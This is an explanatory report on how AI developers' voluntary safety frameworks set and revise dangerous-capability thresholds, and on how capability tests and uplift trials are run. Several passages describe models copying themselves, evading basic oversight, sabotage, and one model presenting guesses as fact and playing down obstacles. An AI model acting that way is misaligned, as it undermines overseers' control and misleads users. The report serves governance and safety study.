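# Voluntary dangerous-capability evaluations and developer-set slowdown thresholds: how they work and where they fall short

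## What capability thresholds are and how developers came to set them

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, specified in advance, at which an AI developer has said it will act. Before releasing a new model, the developer tests whether the model could, for example, guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon. If the model reaches the threshold, the developer has promised to add protections, hold back the release or stop development. Companies began setting their own thresholds in 2023, though no law required it, and a few governments have since based rules on them.

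The thresholds concern frontier models, a loose term for the most advanced general-purpose AI systems at a given time. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) defines a frontier model as one that comes close to or exceeds the average ability of the most capable existing models and also differs from other models in scale, design or mix of abilities. A more capable model can cause harm in more ways, and researchers understand a novel model less well than a familiar one. Some abilities also emerge from training without developers aiming for them, and a harmful ability can arrive together with a useful one, as when a model that writes good code also becomes better at breaking into computers.

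A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. Shevlane and colleagues listed nine abilities worth testing for, including cyberattack, deception, weapons acquisition, building other AI systems, and spreading copies of itself. They distinguished these tests from alignment evaluations, which measure whether a model is inclined to use its abilities harmfully. The distinction matters because a model that refuses dangerous requests may still be able to carry them out, and someone could use that ability by getting around the refusals or by stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Shevlane and colleagues therefore proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it misbehaves.

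The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) set the bar for "severe" harm at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* uses nearly the same figures but counts grave injuries alongside deaths. Bias, misinformation and privacy breaches mostly fall below that bar, and companies handle them under other policies.

An if-then commitment connects the test to an action, in the form "if a model can do X, we will do Y before going further". Y may be a safeguard, which lowers the risk without removing the ability, such as training the model to refuse, monitoring its use or guarding its weights. Y may also be a slowdown, which means deliberately delaying or halting training, internal use or release. A developer's safety framework is the published policy that sets out its thresholds, tests, safeguards and decision process.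 Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework.

### One threshold from beginning to end

Biological weapons are the usual example. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, wrote in 2023 (when it was called ARC Evals) that a person with enough expertise in biology could probably already build a weapon able to start a pandemic. It warned that a future model might make that expertise widely available by guiding would-be terrorists through laboratory protocols.

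To act on that fear, a developer has to say how much help is too much. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), a model could reach "high" risk in this field by improving the available help enough that anyone with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course, could create a biological threat.

The next step is a test, such as the one OpenAI sketched in which biology students write instructions for developing a dangerous agent. Some have only a search engine, others also have the model, and evaluators compare how accurate and complete their answers are. The difference between the groups is the model's uplift, or how much it improves results over other available means. OpenAI also promised to test versions of the model tuned for the harmful task and without safeguards, to show the worst case it knew of. Evaluators call this elicitation, the effort to bring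 out a model's full ability.

Somebody then has to judge whether the result means the threshold has been passed, because writing better instructions is not the same as building a weapon. Under OpenAI's 2023 design, a technical team reported its findings to an internal Safety Advisory Group, which sent a recommendation to the chief executive or a delegate, who made the decision. The board of directors could reverse it.

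If a model has passed the threshold, the developer must take the action it promised. METR's proposal, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), set two requirements for a model that could help with bioweapons. The developer had to prevent users inside or outside the company from getting that help, and it had to secure the weights well enough that no malicious actor could steal them. If it could not prevent misuse, it would not deploy the model, even internally. If it could not prevent theft, it would secure the weights as well as it could and build no more models with such abilities until its security was good enough.

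The last element is a check by someone outside the company. OpenAI wrote that independent third parties would audit its evaluations by reproducing the findings or reviewing the methods. In its worked scenarios, it added the condition "assuming qualified and effective auditors can be found".

The sections that follow take these steps in the same order, from writing the threshold to the outside check.

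In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each put stronger safeguards on new models because their tests could no longer rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon, according to *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a government-commissioned review of the evidence. The companies did this as a precaution, without having shown that the models had crossed the capability threshold.

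### From a research proposal to company policy

The idea of tying decisions about training to test results came out of research in which the companies took part. *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, published in May 2023, had 21 authors, including staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic as well as academics and nonprofit researchers. The paper said that sufficiently worrying results should lead a developer to delay a planned training run or pause one already under way. The developer could then study how the problem arose, change its training methods, or train a smaller model instead. The paper advised companies to prepare for such interruptions by having other work ready for the idle computers and by not promising customers or investors a model on a fixed date. It also distinguished between tests by the developer's own staff, research by outsiders with access to the model, and formal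 audits by an independent body.

Four months later the proposal had become a type of policy. METR defined a responsible scaling policy as one in which a developer specifies what level of ability its current protections can handle, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to continue deploying or scaling up its models until the protections improve. A good policy, in METR's view, needed five parts:

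- limits, the observations that would show that further scaling is or might be unsafe;
- protections, the measures needed to contain the risk;
- evaluation, the procedures for catching early warning signs;
- response, including readiness to pause if protections cannot catch up quickly;
- accountability, so that others can verify that the developer keeps its commitments and does not change them in a rushed or opaque way.

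Anthropic's policy took effect on 19 September 2023, a week before METR published its own description. Anthropic credited the framework behind the policy to METR and Paul Christiano, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center. That autumn, Anthropic told the UK's AI Safety Summit that it was the first major AI company to publish such a policy. Anthropic modelled the policy's structure on the biosafety levels that the US government sets for laboratories handling dangerous organisms. Each AI Safety Level (ASL) was a set of precautions matched to a level of ability. A chess program belonged at ASL-1. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2, which covered systems that show early signs of dangerous ability but are too unreliable to help an attacker much. ASL-3 would apply to a model that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and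 textbooks, or that succeeded half the time on a set of tasks testing whether it could operate and copy itself without human help.

Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined and promised to write the tests for that level before training any ASL-3 model. It compared this approach to building an aeroplane in flight. The policy's strongest commitment was to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever the company's ability to build more powerful models exceeded its ability to take the corresponding precautions.

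OpenAI's beta framework followed on 18 December 2023. It covered four categories of risk: cyberattack; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and model autonomy. OpenAI graded each from low to critical, once without safeguards and once with them. The company would release a model only if its risk with safeguards was medium or below, and would develop it further only if that risk was high or below. OpenAI described a pause as a last resort that might prove necessary.

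Google DeepMind announced its framework on 17 May 2024. In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) explained that the company would identify ways a model could cause severe harm, then determine the minimum capabilities a model would need to play a part in that harm. The company called these minimums Critical Capability Levels and set them in four areas: autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. Its "early warning" tests were meant to alert the company before a model reached one of these levels. Its planned response was weaker than Anthropic's or OpenAI's. If a model triggered a warning, the company would apply a mitigation plan that took account of benefits as well as risks, but it did not promise in the announcement to halt training.

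The practice spread beyond these three companies four days later, when 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul hosted by the United Kingdom and South Korea. The UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), lists Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Samsung, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu among the signatories. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, stating the thresholds at which it would consider a model's risks intolerable unless adequately reduced. If safeguards could not keep the risks below those thresholds, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The companies were to set the thresholds themselves, with advice from governments and other trusted parties "as appropriate".

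More companies have signed the commitments than have published a framework. CSIS, a Washington think tank, counted 20 signatories by mid-2026 in *Toward a Federal Framework*, its comparison of AI rules. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how frameworks change over time, counts twelve developers that have published one. Bengio and colleagues found that the number had more than doubled during 2025, so most of the twelve were late adopters. Mistral AI, Inflection AI and Zhipu were among six signatories without a framework when METR compiled its list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Developers have also kept revising their frameworks. METR's index of the texts, *Published company policies*, has nine versions of Anthropic's policy.

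### The case for conditional promises

In 2023 people who worked on AI disagreed sharply about how dangerous it was. Some wanted a moratorium on development, while others thought it was too early to worry and that researchers had to build more advanced systems to understand the risks. METR's main argument was that both groups could accept the same conditional promise without first settling their disagreement. Development would stop if tests found dangerous abilities and continue if they didn't, so each group would get what it wanted if it was right about the risks. The argument depends on tests accurate enough to show whether a system has dangerous abilities, and METR acknowledged that the science was very new and might not produce measures that caught real warning signs without constant false alarms.

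Another argument was that a rule against shipping the next model until certain safeguards work gives a company's teams a deadline, which a general wish to be careful does not. Anthropic (2026), looking back after two and a half years, called this an "internal forcing function" and counted it among the policy's successes. The company had developed increasingly accurate classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for weapons-related content, to meet its ASL-3 standard, which it put into effect in May 2025. This is Anthropic's own account of its motives, and nobody can observe what it would have built without the policy, but the safeguards exist and other companies have since introduced similar ones.

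METR also hoped that the frameworks would serve as drafts for law. Companies could write and revise them faster than a legislature could act, and regulators could later adopt the procedures that had worked and hire the people who had run them. This has partly happened: the European Union and California now require large developers to have such frameworks. METR expected voluntary commitments to be "insufficient to adequately contain risks from AI" and never offered the frameworks as a replacement for regulation. When the Seoul commitments came out, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, likewise said that other regulatory measures would have to accompany them.

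### What the developer decides

Under a voluntary framework, the company that wants to release a model also decides where to set the capability threshold, whether the model has crossed it, and what happens if it has.

OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that its definitions of the risk levels were "speculative" and said it would refine them as research advanced. A company that is unsure where a threshold belongs has good reason to move it as it learns more, but the freedom to do so also lets the company move a threshold that has become inconvenient.

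The finding that a model has or has not passed a capability threshold depends first on tests that the developer designs, runs and interprets. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group could advise on that finding but not block it, because the company's leadership could decide without the group.

The early texts described the consequence of crossing a threshold in phrases such as "sufficient mitigations", and the developer decided what was sufficient. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a nonprofit's assessment of the leading companies, still found that the frameworks had "weak teeth" and sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear authority to decide. A developer can also withdraw the promise itself, as Anthropic did in February 2026 with its general commitment to pause.

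## Setting the threshold: who draws the line and how precisely

A developer sets a capability threshold by working backwards from a severe harm. It describes how the harm could happen, identifies the step where would-be attackers now fail, and defines the threshold as the capability that would get them past that step. Google DeepMind has set its Critical Capability Levels this way since 2024. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the current version of the policy, keeps this method.

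Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) bases its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons on a specific harm, an attack with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. In the scenario it considers, a well-funded team, with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, designs, tests, produces and spreads an agent. Such a team would currently have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, few of whom would agree to help. Anthropic therefore set the threshold at a model that can replace the specialist.

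A nuclear weapon requires fissile material, special equipment and classified knowledge, obstacles that a model cannot easily remove. OpenAI concluded that it could not fully study the danger outside a classified setting. In 2025 it moved nuclear and radiological weapons to its "Research Categories", which it studies without setting thresholds.

OpenAI sets thresholds only for risks that meet five criteria. There must be a plausible causal path to the harm and a way to measure the relevant ability. The harm must also be severe, "net new" (nobody could have caused it in that form with the tools of about 2021), and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Because the ability must be measurable, one that nobody can yet test for gets no threshold, however dangerous it may be.

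The choice of harm does not by itself determine the capability threshold. OpenAI's legal compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. This is far below the bar in its voluntary framework, where the dollar figure is hundreds of times higher. Yet the legal document's top tiers for cyberattack and biological weapons repeat the voluntary framework's Critical thresholds almost word for word.

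### Capability, risk and compute thresholds

A capability threshold describes what a model can do, while a risk threshold states how much danger is tolerable, as a probability of a given harm. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) gave the example of a rule limiting how many percentage points a model may add to the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of damage. They considered such a rule more principled than a capability threshold, because it addresses what people care about, but harder to apply reliably.

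Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 groups a year try to make a biological weapon, and that access to a model raises each group's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.6%. The model adds 20 × 0.005 = 0.1 successful attacks a year, or about one every ten years. If only two groups try, and the model raises each one's chance by 0.05 percentage points, it adds about one attack every thousand years. Nobody has good data on either the number of groups or the increase in their chances, so two careful analysts could disagree about whether a model exceeds almost any limit.

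A developer can set a capability threshold without estimating how many people will try to cause harm. The threshold can also apply before the developer has built any safeguards, whereas a risk estimate has to include how well the safeguards work. Its weakness is that a description of an ability doesn't explain why the line belongs there. Koessler and colleagues recommended that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions.

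Each of the three companies judges how much risk is tolerable, but none states a probability in its current framework, so others have no figure to dispute. OpenAI promises to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and Google promises to bring it to "an acceptable level". Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that attackers will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe.

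A training-compute threshold counts the arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer knows the approximate count before training starts, and an outsider can estimate it from the number of chips and how long they run. Legislators have favoured this measure for deciding which models a law covers. The European Union's AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations, and California's 2025 law applies above 10^26. But the count is a poor guide to danger. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that advances in reasoning could make new abilities possible with less training than before, and a small specialised model can be more dangerous in its field than a large general one.

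Compute works better as a signal for when to test. Under its October 2024 policy, Anthropic ran a full round of tests after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which combines the amount of computing with how efficiently the algorithms use it. It also ran one after six months of accumulated improvements following the initial training.

### The current wording at three companies

The table paraphrases the thresholds for biological weapons, cyberattack and automated AI research. OpenAI's thresholds date from April 2025, Google's from April 2026 and Anthropic's from July 2026. Anthropic still listed its July version as current on 2 December 2026.

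| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | High: gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, to create a known threat. Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or completes the engineering of a threat with no human involved. | Known weapons: significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage. New weapons: replaces a world-leading specialist. | Tracked: helps actors with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of significant harm. Critical: helps the same actors enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. |
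| Cyberattack | High: automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws. Critical: the definition examined below. | No threshold. | Critical: helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. |
| Automated AI research | High: has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: is a superhuman research agent, or produces a new model generation in a fifth of the time needed in 2024, for several months running. | Could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to about five times the cost, or AI has probably doubled the pace of progress. | Acceleration: has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. Automation: can do the work of any Google team improving AI, at about the same cost. |

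Google's thresholds for weapons and cyberattack are closer to risk thresholds than the others. They refer to "expected harm", which is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, so evaluators cannot establish from a test score alone that a model has reached a threshold. They also need an account of who would attack and how. Google calls these accounts "reference scenarios" but does not set them out in the framework. The framework also does not quantify "severe" or "significant".

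The companies also use different baselines to measure how much a model helps. OpenAI compares it with the tools of 2021, Google with a world without generative AI, and Anthropic, for new weapons, with the best AI models of 2023. A fixed baseline keeps the threshold from rising as models improve. If a company compared each model with the best one already on the market, every release could add only a little, and many small additions could make weapons expertise common without any single model crossing the threshold.

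Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattack. Its 2023 policy defined "catastrophic" harm by a minimum level of deaths and dollar losses, but the current version reserves the word for the gravest harms, such as threats to humanity's existence or the destabilisation of global systems. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August assessment of its models, Mowshowitz (2026) called the lack of a cyberattack threshold odd. He understood the argument that a cyberattack alone would not be catastrophic enough, but thought the company had to deal with the risk in practice.

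For AI research, OpenAI sets its Critical level at five times the 2024 pace of progress, while Anthropic sets its threshold at only a doubling. Google gives no multiple. A company could therefore pass Anthropic's threshold long before it reached OpenAI's.

### OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattack

OpenAI has committed to halting further development of any model that reaches this threshold until the company has specified adequate safeguards, so the threshold's wording matters a great deal. A model equipped with software tools reaches it if the model can find unknown flaws and write working attacks on them "of all severity levels", in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and "without human intervention". A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a general goal.

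OpenAI uses the term "functional zero-day exploits" for methods of attacking software flaws that the maker does not yet know about. "Functional" excludes a report that only describes a bug, but OpenAI does not specify whether an exploit must work on a defended system or whether working on a test machine is enough.

The phrase "of all severity levels" is odd if taken literally, because a model that found only the most severe flaws would fall short of the definition. Security specialists grade flaws by the damage they allow, and OpenAI presumably meant that the model's discoveries must include some of the most serious grade. But someone who wanted to argue that a model was still below the threshold could insist that it find flaws of every grade, or even that it do so in each system tested.

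OpenAI does not specify how many systems count as "many" in its Critical threshold, or how many systems evaluators should try. A model would have ten exploits whether it succeeded in ten of ten attempts or ten of a thousand. OpenAI also does not specify how well protected against attack a "hardened" system must be, though the High threshold's "reasonably hardened" implies that Critical targets should be tougher. A "critical" system might be a power station's controls or a web browser used by a billion people. OpenAI's description of the danger mentions military and industrial systems and OpenAI's own infrastructure.

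The term "real-world" makes the threshold difficult to test. Evaluators can attack current versions of real software on their own machines, but they cannot lawfully break into a working power station to test a model. They have to rely on copies and simulations and argue that the results would carry over to a live network with staff defending it.

The phrase most open to argument is "without human intervention". A person always chooses to start the model and gives it access to tools. OpenAI does not specify whether restarting a stalled attempt or giving an expert hint about where to look counts as intervention. On a strict reading, a model that needed one hint per attack would remain below Critical, although it might let a handful of people do the work of hundreds. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 version, raised this problem with the High threshold,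 saying that AI might "massively boost humans" before it automated their work. The commentary called the High threshold "pretty vague" and the Critical one "extremely high".

The definition also sets no limit on the cost of finding an exploit. A model that finds one for a hundred dollars and a model that needs ten million dollars of computing both meet it, though ordinary criminals could afford to use only the first.

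The alternative criterion, planning and carrying out new attacks, may be easier to meet. OpenAI requires "hardened targets" here too, but leaves out "many", "real-world" and "critical", so a few successes on well-defended test networks might be enough. Whether a model meets the threshold would then depend on what counts as "novel strategies". OpenAI's examples of novel operations include attacks that use new zero-days (previously unknown flaws) or new methods for controlling captured machines. The threshold is much lower if one new zero-day makes a strategy novel than if the whole plan must be new.

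OpenAI has had chances to settle these points. Its legal document gives examples of what a Critical-level model might do, such as directing its own campaign or adapting to defences, but no quantities. In August 2026, the company restated the definition in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, when it announced that it could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra had reached the level. It could say this without deciding how many systems count as "many". The vague wording mattered less here because OpenAI acted on its doubt, but a company that wanted to continue could use the same wording as justification.

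### Anthropic's test of doubled progress

In February 2026 Anthropic set its threshold for AI research at the point where AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". It did not say how it would measure progress, or whether the comparison was with the average pace of those years or the fastest.

A larger ambiguity was what had to double. Just over five weeks later, Anthropic acknowledged that readers could take the sentence to mean either that AI was doubling the rate at which AI systems improve or that it was doubling researchers' productivity. The company said it meant the rate of improvement.

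Doubling the overall rate of progress requires much more than doubling the rate of algorithmic progress if computing grows at its usual rate, as Anthropic's example helps show. Suppose that in an ordinary year the computing used for training triples and algorithms become three times as efficient. The effective scale of training then grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81, so doubling the rate of progress means 81-fold growth in one year. If computing still only triples, algorithms must become 27 times as efficient (3 × 3 × 3), which is three ordinary years of algorithmic progress in one.

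In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, estimated how much more research labour a faster pace of progress would take. She assumed that labour and computing for experiments contribute about equally to better algorithms, so the pace of discovery grows with the square root of labour when computing is held fixed. Because she was unsure how large the speed-up was and how much of it came from AI, she allowed for a pace two to three times the old one, which takes four to nine times the labour. The requirement rises as the easy discoveries run out, and her rough estimate for late 2026 was ten times. On these assumptions, doubling researchers' productivity is a far lower threshold than doubling the pace of progress, and a reader could have taken the February text to mean either.

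The July 2026 version is longer and more exact. For the threshold to be met, Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress at twice the rate it would expect without much help from AI, and also at twice the fastest rate it had seen over at least three model generations without such help. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

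The last condition settles a question that had come up inside Anthropic. AI might take over more of the research while other sources of progress slow down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. The company decided that this would not count, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI, because progress might just continue at the same pace. The threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which the company said had "proven difficult to operationalize". AI could therefore do most of the research without triggering this part of the threshold, although a model able to replace the whole research staff would still meet the other part.

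"Expect" is now the word in the threshold most open to interpretation. It ties the threshold to a forecast about the company, whereas most thresholds concern what a particular model can do. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A few days earlier, Cotra had concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had called it plausible that the company's July models had crossed its early-warning threshold.

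### How the thresholds changed as models improved

The first threshold Anthropic dropped was for autonomous replication, a model's ability to operate and copy itself, which had been one of the two triggers for ASL-3. In October 2024 the company turned it into a "checkpoint" that triggered only more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and had since concluded that abilities at that level did not require ASL-3. The current list of thresholds does not include replication.

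The October 2024 revision also removed the tests that Anthropic had specified in advance and instead required its staff to make a positive case that a model was far enough below each threshold. Anthropic argued that fixed tests could miss new dangers or raise the alarm too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. These are good reasons, but outsiders can no longer check a score on a named test against a published mark, and have to trust the people who chose the evidence for the written case.

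In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. It said dangerous abilities do not naturally arrive in neat groups, and promised instead to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Two months later it put ASL-3 into effect for the first time. The old promise would have required it to have the ASL-4 tests ready by then.

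The thresholds for AI research went through more versions:

- October 2024: Anthropic added a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI development.
- March 2025: it split this in two, with a lower threshold for fully automating entry-level research and a higher one for dramatic acceleration.
- February 2026: it merged the two into a single threshold around dramatic acceleration.
- April and July 2026: it reworded the merged threshold, as described above.

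On 10 February 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level threshold, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later, the merger removed that threshold. A sceptic could conclude from the timing that the company dropped the threshold as its models reached it. In the company's defence, a threshold is of little use if nobody can tell where it lies, and the new policy has a separate threshold for models that people rely on heavily and that could plausibly carry out sabotage, which covers some of the same danger. Anthropic wrote that it "may be sensible" to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds for AI research, but as of July it had not done so.

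GovAI, a research group that studies AI policy, gave qualified approval to the February rewrite as a whole in its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The rewrite also ended the general promise to pause, and GovAI thought it was better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to make commitments it would not follow. GovAI thought that whether the change did good on balance would depend on how Anthropic carried it out and how other companies reacted.

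OpenAI made its largest changes in April 2025, when it dropped the Low and Medium levels. It said they had played no part in how it carried out the framework, but Medium had been the highest risk at which it would release a model. OpenAI replaced that limit with a judgment about whether the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, and called its earlier practice of rerunning capability tests on the safeguarded model "flawed". The new method can account for monitoring and limits on access, which a capability test does not measure, but it leaves more to the people making the judgment.

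The same revision removed persuasion. OpenAI wrote that the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed solutions across society. It announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would handle persuasion through rules on how its models behave, limits on political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. Google, by contrast, has an exploratory threshold for models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. OpenAI's legal document also covers "harmful manipulation", but sets no levels for it.

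OpenAI also moved autonomous replication to its Research Categories, because it considered the explanations of how it would cause harm too immature. In 2023, both companies had treated a model's ability to survive and spread on its own as a central danger. By the spring of 2025, neither would automatically strengthen safeguards because of that ability alone.

Google's April 2026 revision added two thresholds below the Critical ones, called Tracked Capability Levels, which are meant to catch risks that are significant but not severe. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The other covers stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches it when it understands its circumstances and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out the model "significantly undermining human control". This threshold is easier to trigger than one that requires proof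 of the danger, because Google need only be unable to rule the danger out.

Google also has "alert thresholds", set slightly before each Critical level so that a model does not pass the level between tests. When a model sets off an alert, Google may raise the alert threshold if it judges that the risk is still acceptable and the Critical level still distant. That is reasonable when the threshold was set too low, but it would also be the easiest response for a company under pressure to release a model.

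### Who approves a change

At OpenAI, proposed changes to the framework go from the Safety Advisory Group to the chief executive, and the board can reverse the outcome. Decisions about models follow the same process. The company's leadership appoints the group's chair and also appoints its members, who serve one-year terms. The group may ask outside experts for an opinion on the evidence about a model, but the experts have no vote on that evidence or on the thresholds.

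OpenAI's lawyers oversee changes to its legal document, and the company presents important ones to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of its Irish subsidiary. OpenAI has promised to publish the reasons for such changes within 30 days.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is in charge of carrying out the policy and decides how to interpret it. The officer and the chief executive propose changes, and the board approves them. The board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic created to choose some of its directors and keep the company to its public mission. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to request an outside review of the company's risk reports and approve the choice of reviewers. The trust can influence a change to a threshold, but the policy gives it no veto.

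Google discloses the least. It reviews its framework at least once a year, and "the appropriate corporate governance bodies" examine the new version. Google does not name these bodies or their members in the framework.

No outsider has a vote on the thresholds at any of the three companies. Koessler and colleagues argued that regulators have the most legitimacy to decide how much risk is acceptable, since the public bears it. In its current policy, Anthropic similarly recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

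## Running the tests: what a capability evaluation can and cannot show

Developers test for dangerous capabilities in four main ways. The cheapest is a set of questions that a computer can mark within minutes. The most expensive is an experiment in which people attempt a task over days or weeks with the model's help. Two other methods fall between these in cost: tasks that the model carries out itself with software tools, and sessions in which specialists question it at length. A developer can repeat the cheapest tests on every version of a model, but they are the furthest removed from the harm that a capability threshold describes.

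### Question sets

A question set measures what a model knows and how well it reasons about a written problem. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity group SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, consists of multiple-choice questions that include images. Experts who took it averaged 22.1%. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58%, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's tests and safeguards published with it in September.

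Small differences between such scores mean little. When Anthropic updated its software for this test, the score of Claude Opus 5 fell from 59% to 55% and that of Claude Mythos 5 rose from 56% to 59%, which reversed their ranking.

The gap between the models' and the experts' scores is too large to be noise, but the test measures only how well they answer questions, and making a weapon also takes laboratory work. Experts wrote the questions in technical language. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that a novice may not know what to ask, or may not notice when an answer is wrong.

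### Agent tasks and simulated networks

In an agent task, the model gets a goal, tools and limited time, and evaluators score what it produces. This measures whether the model can carry out a plan with many steps. Anthropic uses two long virology tasks in which the model designs the whole process of acquiring a pathogen, and considers a score above 0.80 notable. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 on one and 0.87 on the other.

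Anthropic tests whether a model can design DNA fragments that would get past the screening done by companies that make DNA to order. Nobody tries the designs in a laboratory, so the result depends on the marking scheme. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for one of ten pathogens. But Anthropic found that the automatic marking could pass designs that would not work and reject some that might, and it plans to drop the test.

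Evaluators can score cyberattacks more reliably, because they can run the attack and see whether it works. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to break into a small prepared system and retrieve a hidden piece of text as proof. In a larger test, it has to move from machine to machine through a simulated company network. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs tests of this kind. A simulation without defenders doesn't show whether people would notice the intrusion and shut it down.

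Anthropic built a test of AI research ability, called CoBench, from its own records. The model receives the company's code, logs and internal messages as they stood on a past date, and has to find the cause of a fault that engineers later solved. Another model marks the answer against the known cause. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored below that. The test covers only diagnosing problems that somebody has already identified, but much of a researcher's skill is in choosing which problems to work on.

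### Expert probing

In expert red teaming, specialists spend hours or days trying to get dangerous help from a model and then rate what they received. Anthropic's uplift scale runs from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search, to 4, for rare insights of the kind a world-leading expert could give. Biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median score of 2, which means it saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any Anthropic model a 4.

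Experts can find faults that the question writers did not anticipate. Those who tested Mythos 5.1 reported that it gave yields and doses that proved to be guesses, and that it played down practical obstacles until challenged. Users who knew too little to challenge the model carried forward errors that others caught, so an expert panel is a poor guide to what a novice would achieve. Several experts who tested an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026 concluded that it helped most where the user knew least. According to Anthropic, one expert cautioned that people may simply fail to recognise errors outside their own field.

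Expert probing also lacks a comparison group, so nobody knows how well the same people would have done without the model. In the Amazon study *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) argue that red teaming can prove a dangerous ability exists but gives no stable basis for deciding whether access to a model helps non-experts in general.

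Anthropic tried a variant that used a harmless task of similar difficulty. Five PhD-level biologists, two of them specialists in plant disease, were each paired with an expert in using language models and given 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. The plant-disease specialists' teams scored slightly better overall, but graders could not reliably tell the two groups' submissions apart, and the best non-specialist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model, though no team attempted it that way.

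### Uplift trials

An uplift trial randomly assigns people to work with or without the model, then compares their results. Most biological thresholds concern how much a model helps someone, and uplift trials match that wording more closely than any other test.

Hong and colleagues ran the largest such trial in a physical laboratory. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience. All had internet access, and 77 also had the leading AI models of the time, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, with safety training but no technical instruction. The central tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus, which together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

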